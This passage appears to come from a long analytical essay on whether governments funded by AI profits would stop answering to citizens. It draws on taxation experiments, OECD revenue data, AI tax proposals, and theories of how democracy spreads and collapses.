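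People in taxed neighbourhoods also came to think that the provincial government had more responsibility for public services, and that less of the tax money went missing. But they didn't think it provided those services any better, and they rated its overall performance about the same. They reported no more interest in politics or involvement in national politics than other people, and had less to do with their local city chiefs. The tax seems to have drawn people's attention to the government that was taxing them, without making them more political in general.

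The people who paid were no more likely to take part than those who didn't, which counts against the idea that paying makes people feel entitled to something in return. Weigel thinks bargaining explains the results best, because most comments at the meetings were demands for services or a more inclusive government in exchange for paying in future. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" But some people who had already paid also came, and they could no longer withhold that year's tax. Weigel suggests that the campaign also made complaining seem more worthwhile, by showing people that the government was more capable than they had thought.

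The experiment can't separate the effect of the tax from the effect of the visit, since the same collectors registered people and asked them for money. It also provides very little evidence on whether taxation makes governments more responsive, because the government agreed to hear complaints as part of the research, and Weigel measured whether people made demands, not whether they got anything in response.

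### Whose money it is

Lucy Martin tested a psychological explanation for the demand side with games in Uganda. A leader decided how much of a common fund to share with a citizen, who could then pay to punish him. In some rounds the fund came from a tax on money the citizen already had, and in others it came from outside. Martin expected taxed citizens to punish more because people feel losses more strongly than missed gains.

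Suppose a woman has 100, pays 20 in tax and should get 20 back in services, but the leader keeps 10 of it. She is 10 worse off than when she started. If losses feel twice as bad as missed gains, this bothers her as much as missing out on a gain of 20. Another woman pays no tax and gets services worth 10 instead of 20, so she has only missed a gain of 10. If punishing the leader costs 15, the taxpayer will do it and the other woman won't, although he has stolen the same amount in both cases.

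In Martin's games, taxation made citizens about 12 per cent more willing to punish the leader, and about 30 per cent among those with the most experience of paying taxes in real life. The games isolate the psychological effect of taxation well, but punishing a leader in a game takes a few seconds and carries no danger.

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) describes an experiment in a setting closer to real politics. It involved 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas income, before an election for district head in 2010. Canvassers had one group pay a simulated tax and told them how much of the district's budget came from taxes. They told the other group how much came from windfalls, such as oil revenue and central government grants. Everyone could then send a postcard with their views.

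According to an earlier version of the study, the tax group was 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to use the postcard to express dissatisfaction with the district head. But the group was no more likely to send a postcard at all, and its survey answers showed no greater willingness to take part in politics.

Paler also told some people in both groups how the district spent its money. Many concluded that the government was doing worse than they had thought, and the windfall group cared just as much about misused money as the tax group. This is encouraging for a state with AI revenue, because it suggests that people who pay no tax can still object to waste if somebody shows it to them. But they may be less inclined to look for it, and a government with plenty of money has little reason to publish its accounts.

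Other researchers later reran Paler's analysis with her data and code. They reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, four of them only approximately, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online database of replications. The rerun checked her calculations and didn't test whether people in another district would react the same way.

In 2019, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack reported larger survey experiments in Ghana and Uganda, in which people were as ready to demand accountability for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes. In related work with Martin, de la Cuesta, Milner and Nielson argue that people demand accountability for money they regard as their own, whatever its source. Paying a tax can make people feel this way, but many Ghanaians may already think the country's oil belongs to them. This would also explain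 Paler's result, since her tax group felt more ownership of the budget.

These results don't necessarily contradict Martin's games, where people gave up money they had been holding. Survey respondents only hear about where the government's money comes from, so they have no loss to be angry about. In another survey experiment, people in Algeria received personalised comparisons with Tunisia, a neighbour without much oil, and were told that their own government had come to rely more on oil. They then thought better of the government's performance, but were about as likely as other respondents to say they would protest.

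People might feel less entitled to an AI company's profits, which belong to its shareholders, than to oil money or their own taxes. Citizens can easily see an oil field as national property, and under many constitutions it is. A government could try to make people feel more entitled to AI profits by taking a public stake in AI companies or paying everyone a dividend. The research suggests that this might make people watch more closely how the money is spent, although nobody has tested it with AI revenue.

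### What local governments do with tax money

Studies of local governments provide more evidence about the supply side, because they track how officials spend money from different sources. Lucie Gadenne studied a Brazilian programme that helped municipalities improve their tax administration. The programme raised local tax revenue by roughly a tenth, and the municipalities used the money to build more and better school facilities. She found that increases in federal grants, which depend on population and which municipalities could spend just as freely, had no effect on the schools.

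Municipalities chose whether to join the programme, and mayors who work to collect taxes may also be keener to build schools. Gadenne reduced this problem by comparing municipalities that joined at different times, but better mayors may have joined earlier.

Luis Martínez reached a similar conclusion in Colombia, where municipalities collect property taxes and receive oil royalties. Royalties rise and fall with world oil prices, and property tax revenue rises when officials update the land register. Neither change depends much on how well the mayor is doing his job. Martínez found that extra tax revenue improved local services much more than the same amount of extra royalties did. Higher royalties were also followed by more disciplinary cases against local officials.

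These two studies fit the view that governments take more care with taxpayers' money, but they can't show why. Officials may fear that people will stop paying (the supply side), or people may watch the budget more closely once they are paying for it. Voters may also notice a bigger tax bill more easily than a bigger transfer from the capital.

Cassidy (2023), in *Revenue Persistence and Public Service Delivery*, offers an explanation based on how long revenue lasts rather than on accountability. Oil revenue goes up and down, while a better tax system usually keeps bringing in money. A sensible mayor won't open a school if he may be unable to pay the teachers in three years. Cassidy could test this in Indonesia because a national reform permanently increased the general grants to some districts, while districts with oil and gas got temporary increases in revenue, and taxpayers didn't pay directly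 for either.

The permanent grants clearly improved public services, but the temporary oil and gas revenue did not. In an earlier version of the paper, Cassidy estimated that a permanent increase of about $100 per person improved services by half a standard deviation. The estimates for oil and gas revenue were precise enough to rule out even a moderate improvement.

Cassidy's result is probably the most important for the AI argument, because the Indonesian districts spent money well even though they had not raised it from their residents. It especially weakens the inference from the Colombian study, because the royalties there rose and fell with the price of oil. It is less clear that it explains Gadenne's findings, since a Brazilian town whose population grows past a threshold might expect to keep its larger grant. If AI revenue were steadier than oil revenue, Cassidy's result would give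 some reason to expect governments to spend it on schools and clinics.

The Indonesian districts had reasons other than revenue to provide services. They had elected councils and heads, and the national government could supervise them. Nobody supervises a national government in the same way. So the result shows that a government can serve people well without needing their taxes if it still answers to somebody, but it doesn't show that a government that answers to nobody would serve them well.

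### When people refuse a new tax

Experiments leave out much of what makes taxation political, such as street protests and a finance minister who needs the money by the end of the year. Ghana introduced a value added tax of 17.5 per cent in March 1995. Large protests followed, several people died, and the government withdrew the tax within months. It reintroduced the tax at 10 per cent in 1998, after much more consultation. It added 2.5 percentage points for a new education fund in 2000, and another 2.5 for national health insurance a few years later.

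Ghana ended up with a tax about as large as the one that had caused the protests, but the government had to promise to spend much of the money in particular ways. The case shows both mechanisms, as people made demands and a government that needed revenue met some of them. The return of competitive elections in 1992 also helped, because the opposition could organise the protests and the government had to worry about losing office.

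In June 2024 Kenyans protested against a finance bill that would have raised many taxes. On 25 June some of them broke into parliament, and the police shot and killed protesters. President William Ruto announced the next day that he wouldn't sign the bill, and he dismissed most of his cabinet in July. In December he signed another law that brought back some of the measures. The protests stopped the bill and led to the dismissals, but they didn't produce a new institution that would give the protesters a say over later taxes. Dozens of people died in the protests, which suggests that even a government in urgent need of revenue may try force first.

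Governments funded by AI would presumably have fewer of these confrontations, because they could avoid asking people for money. When a government does ask, people have a shared grievance, a deadline and something the government wants. Tax withholding has already removed some of these conditions for most wage earners in rich countries.

### Taking a large tax away

Experiments have mostly added a small tax in a poor country for a short time, whereas the AI argument is about removing a large tax in a rich one. In Kananga, a $2 property tax was about a sixth of 1 per cent of the average household's yearly income. Weigel notes that developed countries collect around 40 per cent of GDP in taxes, compared with around 10 per cent in poor countries with weak states. Even if the effect of a tax grows with its size, nobody knows how far a result from Kananga would apply to Germany.

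It also matters whether a tax is being imposed or removed. In Martin's theory people react because a tax takes away something they have, so removing the tax should make them less angry. But they may still feel that the government owes them something, especially if they paid taxes for decades and have come to rely on public services. Taking away a pension would be a loss, just as imposing a tax is. The psychological evidence may therefore imply that people would keep making demands long after they had stopped paying taxes, the opposite of what Luciani expected from people in rentier states.

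No experiment so far has changed what the whole state depends on. The property tax in Kananga raised just under 5 per cent of the province's revenue, so the provincial government needed residents' money only a little more than before. In the AI argument, the whole tax base changes, and people lose their value as workers and soldiers at about the same time. We couldn't predict the result by adding up the effects of many small taxes.

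In 2006 China abolished its agricultural tax, which had applied to a very large group of people. Taxes and fees on farmers had caused many rural protests in the 1990s. The sociologist Zhou Feizhou argued that year that township governments had previously extracted money from the countryside, which at least required them to deal with the people living there. After the reforms, they depended on funds from higher levels of government, and he described them as floating above the villages.

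This is close to what the supply-side theory predicts for AI, but farmers didn't become worse off. In the same years the central government expanded rural health insurance and stopped charging rural families for compulsory schooling. The government had other reasons to care about farmers, including fear of the unrest that the taxes had caused. Chinese farmers also had very little formal say to lose, so the case can't show what would happen to voters in a democracy.

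Alaska provides better evidence about voters, though on a much smaller scale. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, when oil revenue was plentiful, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund created with oil revenue. Alaskans have strongly resisted losing this money. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than four-fifths of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for state government. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the winner of the next election for governor had promised to restore it.

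Alaskans paid no state income tax, yet they watched the state's money closely and punished politicians over it, as the research on ownership would suggest. But they cared most about their own dividend cheques, and in 2019 the new governor vetoed a large part of the state university's funding while trying to pay bigger dividends. Alaskans still paid federal income tax, and most had jobs, but their influence over the dividend came from their votes.

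## Government revenue when AI replaces labour

Alaska could give up its income tax because oil money had already replaced the revenue. According to the AI argument, AI profits will do the same for whole countries. That would be a large change, since governments in most rich countries still get more money from taxing people's work than from any other source.

### What governments live on now

In 2024, taxes in OECD countries averaged 34.1 per cent of GDP, the highest level on record. The latest year with a full breakdown is 2023. The table, based on the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), gives each tax as a percentage of total tax revenue.

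| Tax | OECD average | Germany | United States | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social contributions | 25.5 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 15.6 |
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| Value added tax (VAT) | 20.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8 | 8.2 | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 21.5 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Other | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

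Social contributions are mostly charged on pay. Wages were the largest source of personal income tax in all 29 countries that gave the OECD (2025) a breakdown, and supplied at least 60 per cent of it in 24 of them. The tax also falls on pensions, self-employment and capital. If wages supply about 70 per cent of personal income tax, then social contributions and income tax on wages together make up roughly 42 per cent of all tax revenue in the average OECD country. That excludes the tax workers pay when they spend their wages.

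AI has not visibly changed this mix. Between 2023 and 2024, personal income tax rose as a share of GDP in 28 of 36 OECD countries, and social contributions rose in 26. Corporate tax revenue fell in more places than it rose, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, which also covers poorer countries. Real wages rose in 35 of the 38 OECD countries in 2025, according to London Loves Business' *Taxes on labour continue to rise across OECD countries* (2026). However, most of the revenue figures stop at 2024, so they would not show any effect of the much more capable AI systems released since.

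Ireland shows that a country can come to rely on companies for tax revenue without AI replacing workers. A small number of American multinationals pay much of its corporation tax. The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026) reports that corporation tax receipts have grown nearly fivefold since 2015, to almost €33 billion in 2025. Companies now supply a larger share of tax revenue, although the government also collects much more from workers than it did in 2015, with income tax receipts more than doubling to almost €37 billion.

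### Share, amount and the harm from losing it

An example shows the difference between these two measures. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. Output starts at 100, and labour receives 60 per cent of it. AI then reduces labour's share to 20 per cent, while output either stays at 100 or triples.

| | Labour income | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Labour's part |
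|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 69% |
| With AI, no growth | 20 | 6 | 16 | 22 | 27% |
| With AI, output triples | 60 | 18 | 48 | 66 | 27% |

When output triples, workers pay as much tax as before, but their taxes make up a much smaller share of tax revenue. A ruler who wanted only to maximise revenue, like the one in Bates and Lien's model, would still give up something worth almost 18 to keep those taxes, but he would be less willing to side with workers against the owners of capital. Before AI, losing a tenth of labour's taxes would cost him 1.8, and losing a tenth of capital's would cost him 0.8. Afterwards, the loss from labour would still be 1.8, but the loss from capital would be 4.8.

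The harm from losing labour's taxes depends on how much the government needs. Suppose it needs 26 to pay for its officials and army. Without labour's taxes, it would have only 8 before AI, 16 with AI and no growth, and 48 with AI and tripled output. But spending may grow with revenue, as Philip II's did when silver arrived. If the government had come to spend all 66 it collected after output tripled, it would be 18 short without labour's taxes. It could replace them by raising the tax on capital from 20 to 27.5 per cent. Before AI, it would have had to raise that tax to 65 per cent.

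The harm a government would suffer from losing workers' taxes is probably the best guide to whether those taxpayers can force a concession, because it takes into account the government's other sources of money. Workers' share of revenue is easier to measure, and it matters most when workers and AI owners want opposite policies. The absolute amount workers pay can stay high long after they have lost most of their leverage.

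A falling labour share also does not necessarily make workers poorer. In the United States it fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in the labour share accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output enough to outweigh workers' smaller share of it. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. Their model assumes competitive markets, so it would not apply if a few AI companies could charge high prices. It also implies that further falls reduce wages once the labour share is below a certain level, and 20 per cent might well be below that level.

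### Paying a tax and being able to withhold it

The person who pays a tax to the government is often not the person who ends up poorer because of it. Economists use the term "tax incidence" for who ends up poorer. Who could stop the activity that produces the revenue matters more for a government's dependence than either of these.

| Tax | Who sends the money | Who mostly bears it | Who could stop the activity |
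|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax on wages | Employer | Worker | Worker, by working less |
| Employers' social contributions | Employer | Worker, through lower pay | Worker or employer |
| VAT | Shop | Customer | Customer, by buying less |
| Corporate income tax | Company | Shareholders, and to some extent workers and customers | Company, by investing elsewhere |

The third column simplifies a long dispute, particularly over corporate tax. But the table shows that a worker whose employer withholds her tax keeps some leverage because she can work less. If an AI system could take over her job, the government could tax her employer's extra profit instead of her wages.

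Consumption taxes can make people look much more important to the budget than they are. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay an unemployed woman 120 a month. She spends all of it, including 20 on VAT. The revenue statistics record 20 in consumption tax, but the government has spent 120 to get it. If she stopped shopping in protest, the government could cut off her payments and be 100 better off. A nurse in a private clinic who spends 120 of her own pay also pays 20 in VAT, and the government loses that revenue if she stops spending.

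If most people lived on government payments, VAT might still supply a fifth of revenue even though they had almost no power to withhold it. Governments already tax some of the money they pay out. Taxes on pensions and social benefits make up 25 per cent of personal income tax revenue in Denmark and nearly 30 per cent in Italy, according to the OECD, although these figures include occupational pensions.

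### When AI revenue arrives late

In the example without growth, total revenue falls from 26 to 22. Revenue could also fall for a while even if AI later made the country much richer. If labour's share fell to 40 per cent before output grew, revenue would be 24, and output would have to grow by about 8 per cent to bring it back to 26. Companies may also pay corporate taxes late in the transition. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it, so a company that keeps building data centres may report little taxable profit for years.

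A government in this position would depend more on the people still working. If it kept the capital tax at 20 per cent for fear of driving companies away, it would have to raise the tax on labour from 30 to 35 per cent to collect 26 again. It would then lose 35 in labour tax, instead of 30, for each 100 of wages that disappeared. People who still had well-paid jobs would gain leverage over the government, but those who had lost their jobs would not.

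*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* estimates the effect of automation on government budgets in the European Union, where labour is taxed at an average rate of 37.0 per cent and capital at 19.6 per cent. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points. That income is now taxed at the lower capital rate, so revenue is about 0.8 per cent of output lower than it would otherwise have been. A small rise in the relative cost of public services brings the increase in the deficit to nearly 1 per cent of output.

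Output grows by 12 per cent in this scenario and tax receipts rise too. The deficit still grows, because people want more health care and education as they get richer, and receipts grow more slowly than the economy. If the government kept public services at their existing level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 per cent of output. It could expand them by 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit, but people would want 11.3 per cent. It could also let pensions and benefits rise only with prices or wages, which would more than close the gap. Whether it did so would depend on how voters reacted, which the model leaves out.

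The result is worse if foreigners own the new capital. The deficit can then grow even if public services don't, because income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and perhaps the capital tax. European countries that rent American AI systems could face this problem.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a model that suggests whom governments might still be able to tax. In the model, AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace, while the pay of the engineers and researchers who build it grows faster than the economy. If one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, so the government can't compensate those workers by taxing the company alone and has to tax the engineers and researchers too. Later the company's profits become large enough to pay for all the compensation. Jackson and Kanik assume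 that taxes don't make anyone work less or leave. But AI engineers are among the workers most able to move abroad, which would give them considerable bargaining power when the government most needed their taxes.

### New taxes on consumption and AI

Higher tax rates couldn't make up for a very low labour share. *Position* repeats a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour as a share of GDP:

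(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work when they keep less of their pay. If *ε* is 0.5 and labour's share is 60 per cent, maximum revenue is 46 per cent of GDP. If labour's share is 20 per cent, the maximum is 18 per cent of GDP, about half of what the average OECD government now collects. Reaching it would take a tax rate of 91 per cent.

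In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood expect the main source of tax revenue to shift from labour to consumption, and later to capital. When AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, consumption taxes can raise most of the money. But AI owners pay these taxes only when they spend their profits, so an owner who earns 100, spends 10 and reinvests the rest pays only 2 under a 20 per cent tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that consumption taxes could fail if AI used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

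Korinek and Lockwood treat that later tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. A high tax pays for more consumption now but leaves less AI capital to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present. The calculation assumes that people can still choose the rate and collect the tax. Part of the worry about gradual disempowerment is that they would lose that ability.

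*Position* favours a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text or other data that an AI model reads and produces and that AI companies use to bill customers. A 10 per cent rate would add $10 in tax to a $100 bill. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count, and the money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, which would help countries that have no large AI companies of their own.

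The proposal exempts AI that businesses buy to produce something else. This follows Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who advise in *The future of tax policy* distinguishing final AI services from productive investment, because taxing investment would slow growth. But a firm that replaced its call centre with AI would then pay no token tax on that AI. The tax would therefore do little to remove AI's tax advantage over workers, which is the usual reason given for taxing robots. It would also raise little money at first. If households spent 1 per cent of GDP on AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise 0.1 per cent of GDP, whereas taxes on work now raise around 14 per cent.

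Adopting the tax early, as *Position* recommends, could help pay for public services. It would not preserve a government's reason to care about its citizens, because a government that raised a lot of money this way would depend partly on AI for its revenue. A tax that slowed the replacement of workers might preserve more of their leverage. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones, but it examines workers' incentives, not their political influence.

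### Taxing AI companies or owning shares in them

A government can also get revenue from AI by owning shares in AI companies. It could buy the shares or require companies to hand them over. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for an equity tax, which AI companies would pay in shares instead of cash.

Suppose an AI company earns 100. The table compares a 20 per cent tax on its profits with a 20 per cent shareholding, ignoring other taxes.

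| What the company does | Tax revenue | Dividend to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Reports all profit at home and pays it out | 20 | 20 |
| Reports 60 in a tax haven and pays everything out | 8 | 20 |
| Reports all profit at home and reinvests it | 20 | 0, but the shares gain value |

Owning shares protects a government against profit shifting, and it can hold them in foreign companies that it has no power to tax. But it may wait years for cash, and it loses money if the shares fall. Singapore regularly uses returns on public investments as income, and they now pay for about a fifth of government spending. The United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, paying mostly with money it had already promised the company as grants. It got no seat on the board, so owning shares doesn't necessarily give a government much control.

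The share of AI income a government captures may matter more than the method it uses. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) estimates how productive AI would have to be to fund payments to the American population worth 11 per cent of GDP. If the government captured about 15 per cent of AI income, through taxes, shareholdings or other claims, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks it performs. Capturing 33 per cent would lower this to 3.2 times. By the same formula, capturing all AI income would lower it only to about 1.5 times. The model assumes that investment remains a fixed share of output however much the government captures, so it probably overstates the benefit of capturing a very large share.

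Nayebi also finds that less competition among AI companies makes the payments easier to fund, because higher profits give the government more to collect. A government that relied on those profits, through taxes or shares, would have a financial reason to protect the companies from competitors, even though its citizens would pay more for AI.

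## Whether representation outlasts the conditions that produced it

A government funded by AI profits would already have a parliament, courts and voters. The AI argument depends on the assumption that these institutions would weaken once the government stopped needing its people, because that need created them. But institutions can survive for reasons other than those that created them. Roman citizens went on electing their magistrates for more than a century after they stopped paying the *tributum*. In the best-known economic theory of how ordinary people got the vote, the powerful grant it for one reason and might take it back for another.

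### Why the rich let the poor vote

In nineteenth-century Europe the rich extended the vote even though they could expect poorer voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did so because they feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with money alone. In their model, as in the one Ticchi and Vindigni later built for soldiers, people don't believe a promise of money, because it could be broken once the danger that prompted it has passed.

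Suppose a revolution would make a poor person better off by 4 a year from then on, and the rich can afford to give her at most 6 a year. If a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, and the rich pay only in those years, she can expect 6 this year and an average of 0.6 a year afterwards, so she prefers revolution. With the vote, the poor can set taxes themselves, and she collects the 6 every year. The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they grant the vote.

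If a revolt were possible in nine years out of ten, she could expect an average of 5.4 a year without the vote, and the rich could keep their power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got full democracy. Taken literally, the model implies that if a dictatorship used surveillance to make revolts rarer, but no less dangerous when they came, it would become more likely to grant the vote. It would have no reason to offer anything only if it could rule out revolt altogether.

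The history fits the theory fairly well. Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded the British reform of 1867, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to about 2.5 million. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, but also that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to votes for women.

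Von Knebel doubts that fear of overthrow was the main reason for democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns aren't noticeably more democratic. The comparison of gun ownership is a weak objection, since the crowds that frightened nineteenth-century governments relied mostly on numbers and disruption rather than guns.

### When taking the vote back is worthwhile

The 2000 model can't show whether democracy would survive automation, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) allow the rich to overthrow a democracy. They had in mind Latin American countries such as Argentina, which gave all men the vote in 1912 and then had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with democracy returning in between.

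In this model, the rich compare the taxes they would avoid with the cost of a coup, which disrupts the economy. They also consider how long they could keep power before unrest forced them to restore the vote. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers and does not discount later income.

| Situation | Tax avoided per year | Years in power | Cost of coup | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
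| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 60 | −10 |
| Revolt becomes harder | 10 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| A coup disrupts the economy less | 10 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Voters tax the rich more | 20 | 5 | 60 | 40 |

So the threat of revolt helps protect an existing democracy by limiting what anyone could gain from ending it. AI could plausibly change all three quantities. Automated policing would make revolt harder, machines would keep working through a coup, and greater inequality would give voters more reason to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson add that democracy may be less secure where the economy depends heavily on natural resources, since voters can tax these heavily without doing much economic damage. The same might apply to AI profits. But research on oil has found no average effect on existing democracies, so the danger may be smaller than the model implies.

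In the model, voters can also make a coup less likely by cutting taxes during a recession, when the rich would lose least from one, although the rich know that taxes will rise again later. Spreading ownership more widely works better, because voters in a more equal country have less reason to tax the rich heavily in future. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would be a modern equivalent of the land reforms that Acemoglu and Robinson discuss. They warn that owners may mount a coup before a reform takes effect, and cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

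### Two forecasts of democratic decline

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used this theory to argue that democracy would probably decline. He first pointed out that states have existed for about five thousand years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Other trends lasting about two centuries have reversed, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece. He thought there was about a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now, if people and states still existed. One reader objected that he hadn't counted how many such trends reversed and how many lasted, and suggested staying closer to even odds until somebody had.

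Garfinkel then explained why democracy had spread when it did. In farming societies, landowners feared that poor voters would divide up their land. Industrial wealth was harder to divide and, as in Boix's theory, easier to move. Factory owners also gained from public schools, because they needed educated workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, since workers lived close together in cities, served in mass armies and could stop production.

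He expects automation to reverse most of this. Many people would live on welfare payments and would have good reason to demand more from owners whose wealth plainly owed little to merit. The owners would gain nothing from educating these people. Strikes would be pointless, and machines could break up protests.

This is a good explanation of why few dictatorships would become democracies after automation. It is less convincing about countries that are already democratic, where the elite would have to overthrow democracy, not just refuse to introduce it. But over a thousand years this difference may not matter much. A democracy with a 1-in-200 chance of collapse each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting two centuries, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Until now, many countries that lost democracy have recovered it. If automation prevented recovery, even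 quite stable democracies would gradually disappear.

Von Knebel separates the two questions more clearly in his 2026 review of the research. He attributes the rise of democracy to growing equality, the need for soldiers and the value of educated workers, and its survival to the stronger economies, success in war and better use of information that have given democracies an advantage over dictatorships. For example, he cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors that income per head rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes a democracy. Soviet planners, by contrast, could never process enough information to run their economy well.

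He thinks AI could erode each of these advantages, and that the informational one is the most likely to vanish, because a dictatorship could use AI to analyse huge amounts of data centrally. That may be right, but these are advantages for a whole country. They help to explain why democracies did better than their rivals in the twentieth century, but not why a president who has just lost an election leaves office, since he might accept slower growth to stay in power.

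### Elections, parties and courts

A president leaves office partly because many people would resist if he stayed. Rival parties want their turn in office, and members of his own party may not want him to rule for life. None of this depends on where the government gets its money. If AI companies paid all the taxes, an opposition party could still win votes by promising people a larger share of the money.

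Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, studied 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimate that an average early twenty-first-century democracy with an income per head of $1,000 had slightly more than a one-in-three chance of lasting another twenty years. The chance was 75 per cent at $10,000 and 97 per cent at $20,000. Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gradually took control of the state, was the main exception among richer countries.

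These figures exclude income from oil, which doesn't protect democracy in the same way. It is unclear whether AI profits would act like ordinary wealth or more like oil income. If wealth protects democracy because it comes with educated workers and many independent businesses, a country could become much richer through AI without its democracy becoming any safer.

Brownlee and Miao also looked at 30 democracies that had become noticeably less fair or free between 2000 and 2019, and found that 22 stayed democracies. Von Knebel, however, reports that only a fifth of democracies avoid collapse once such a decline begins. The research behind that figure goes back to 1900, so it includes the many collapses between the world wars. The newer data are probably a better guide to rich democracies today, but some of the declines may not have finished when the data ended.

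Since 2000, military coups have become less common and takeovers by elected leaders more common. This is a problem for the 2001 model, in which the rich act together to overthrow a government of the poor. Erdoğan, for example, had won elections and had millions of poorer supporters. A leader like him needs enough control over the courts, the media and the security forces to stop anyone from replacing him, whether or not the country still needs its taxpayers.

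South Korea shows how these protections work in a rich country. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, 190 members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end it, and he backed down. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. It noted that the assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. So even a strong parliament and court relied on the reluctance of soldiers and police. Machines doing the same jobs would hold back only if somebody had designed them to obey the law over the president.

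### Democracies that ended the draft

Some democracies have already stopped depending on their people for conscripts, and they still hold competitive elections. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and France, Spain, Italy and Germany followed between 2001 and 2011.

In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 by constitutional amendment, largely because many Americans thought it unfair to draft men who were too young to vote. The draft ended two years later, but eighteen-year-olds kept the vote. Taking it away would have required another amendment, ratified by three-quarters of the states, and would have angered millions of voters. Democracy can also break down while conscription continues, as it did in Turkey.

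Countries have ended conscription and remained democracies. This is good evidence that democracies don't need a draft, but weak evidence about what AI would do, because these countries' governments still needed young people as workers, taxpayers and volunteers for the army. Most of them were also rich and faced no immediate threat of invasion, so their democracies were fairly safe anyway. Several also kept the legal power to bring the draft back.

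### People who lost the vote

In February 1848 a revolution in Paris led to the vote for all French men. In June the army crushed an uprising by Parisian workers. Two years later, after left-wing candidates had won several by-elections, the National Assembly introduced new restrictions, including a three-year residence requirement that excluded many workers who had moved to find jobs. By Acemoglu and Robinson's account, 2.8 million men lost the vote. This looks much like the sequence the AI argument predicts. People won the vote by threatening the government, then lost the power to threaten it and soon afterwards lost the vote. However, the vote for all men was only two years old. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte restored it when he seized power in 1851, but elections no longer decided who ruled France.

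Black Americans lost the right to vote on a larger scale and for much longer. About a million formerly enslaved men gained political rights after the Civil War, according to a column on VoxEU. Federal troops helped to protect them at first, but after 1877 the government stopped using the army for this. White Democrats regained control through violence and fraud, and from 1890 Southern states adopted new constitutions and laws with poll taxes and literacy tests. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

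The economist Suresh Naidu has estimated that Black workers as a group lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 per cent. Farmland in the affected counties became 3.5 per cent more valuable, even though the Black population fell by 4 per cent.

Lost leverage only partly explains why Black workers lost the vote. Landowners still needed them to pick cotton by hand, and taking away their vote helped landowners get the same labour more cheaply. As in Prussia, the powerful depended heavily on people's work, which gave them a reason to control those people.

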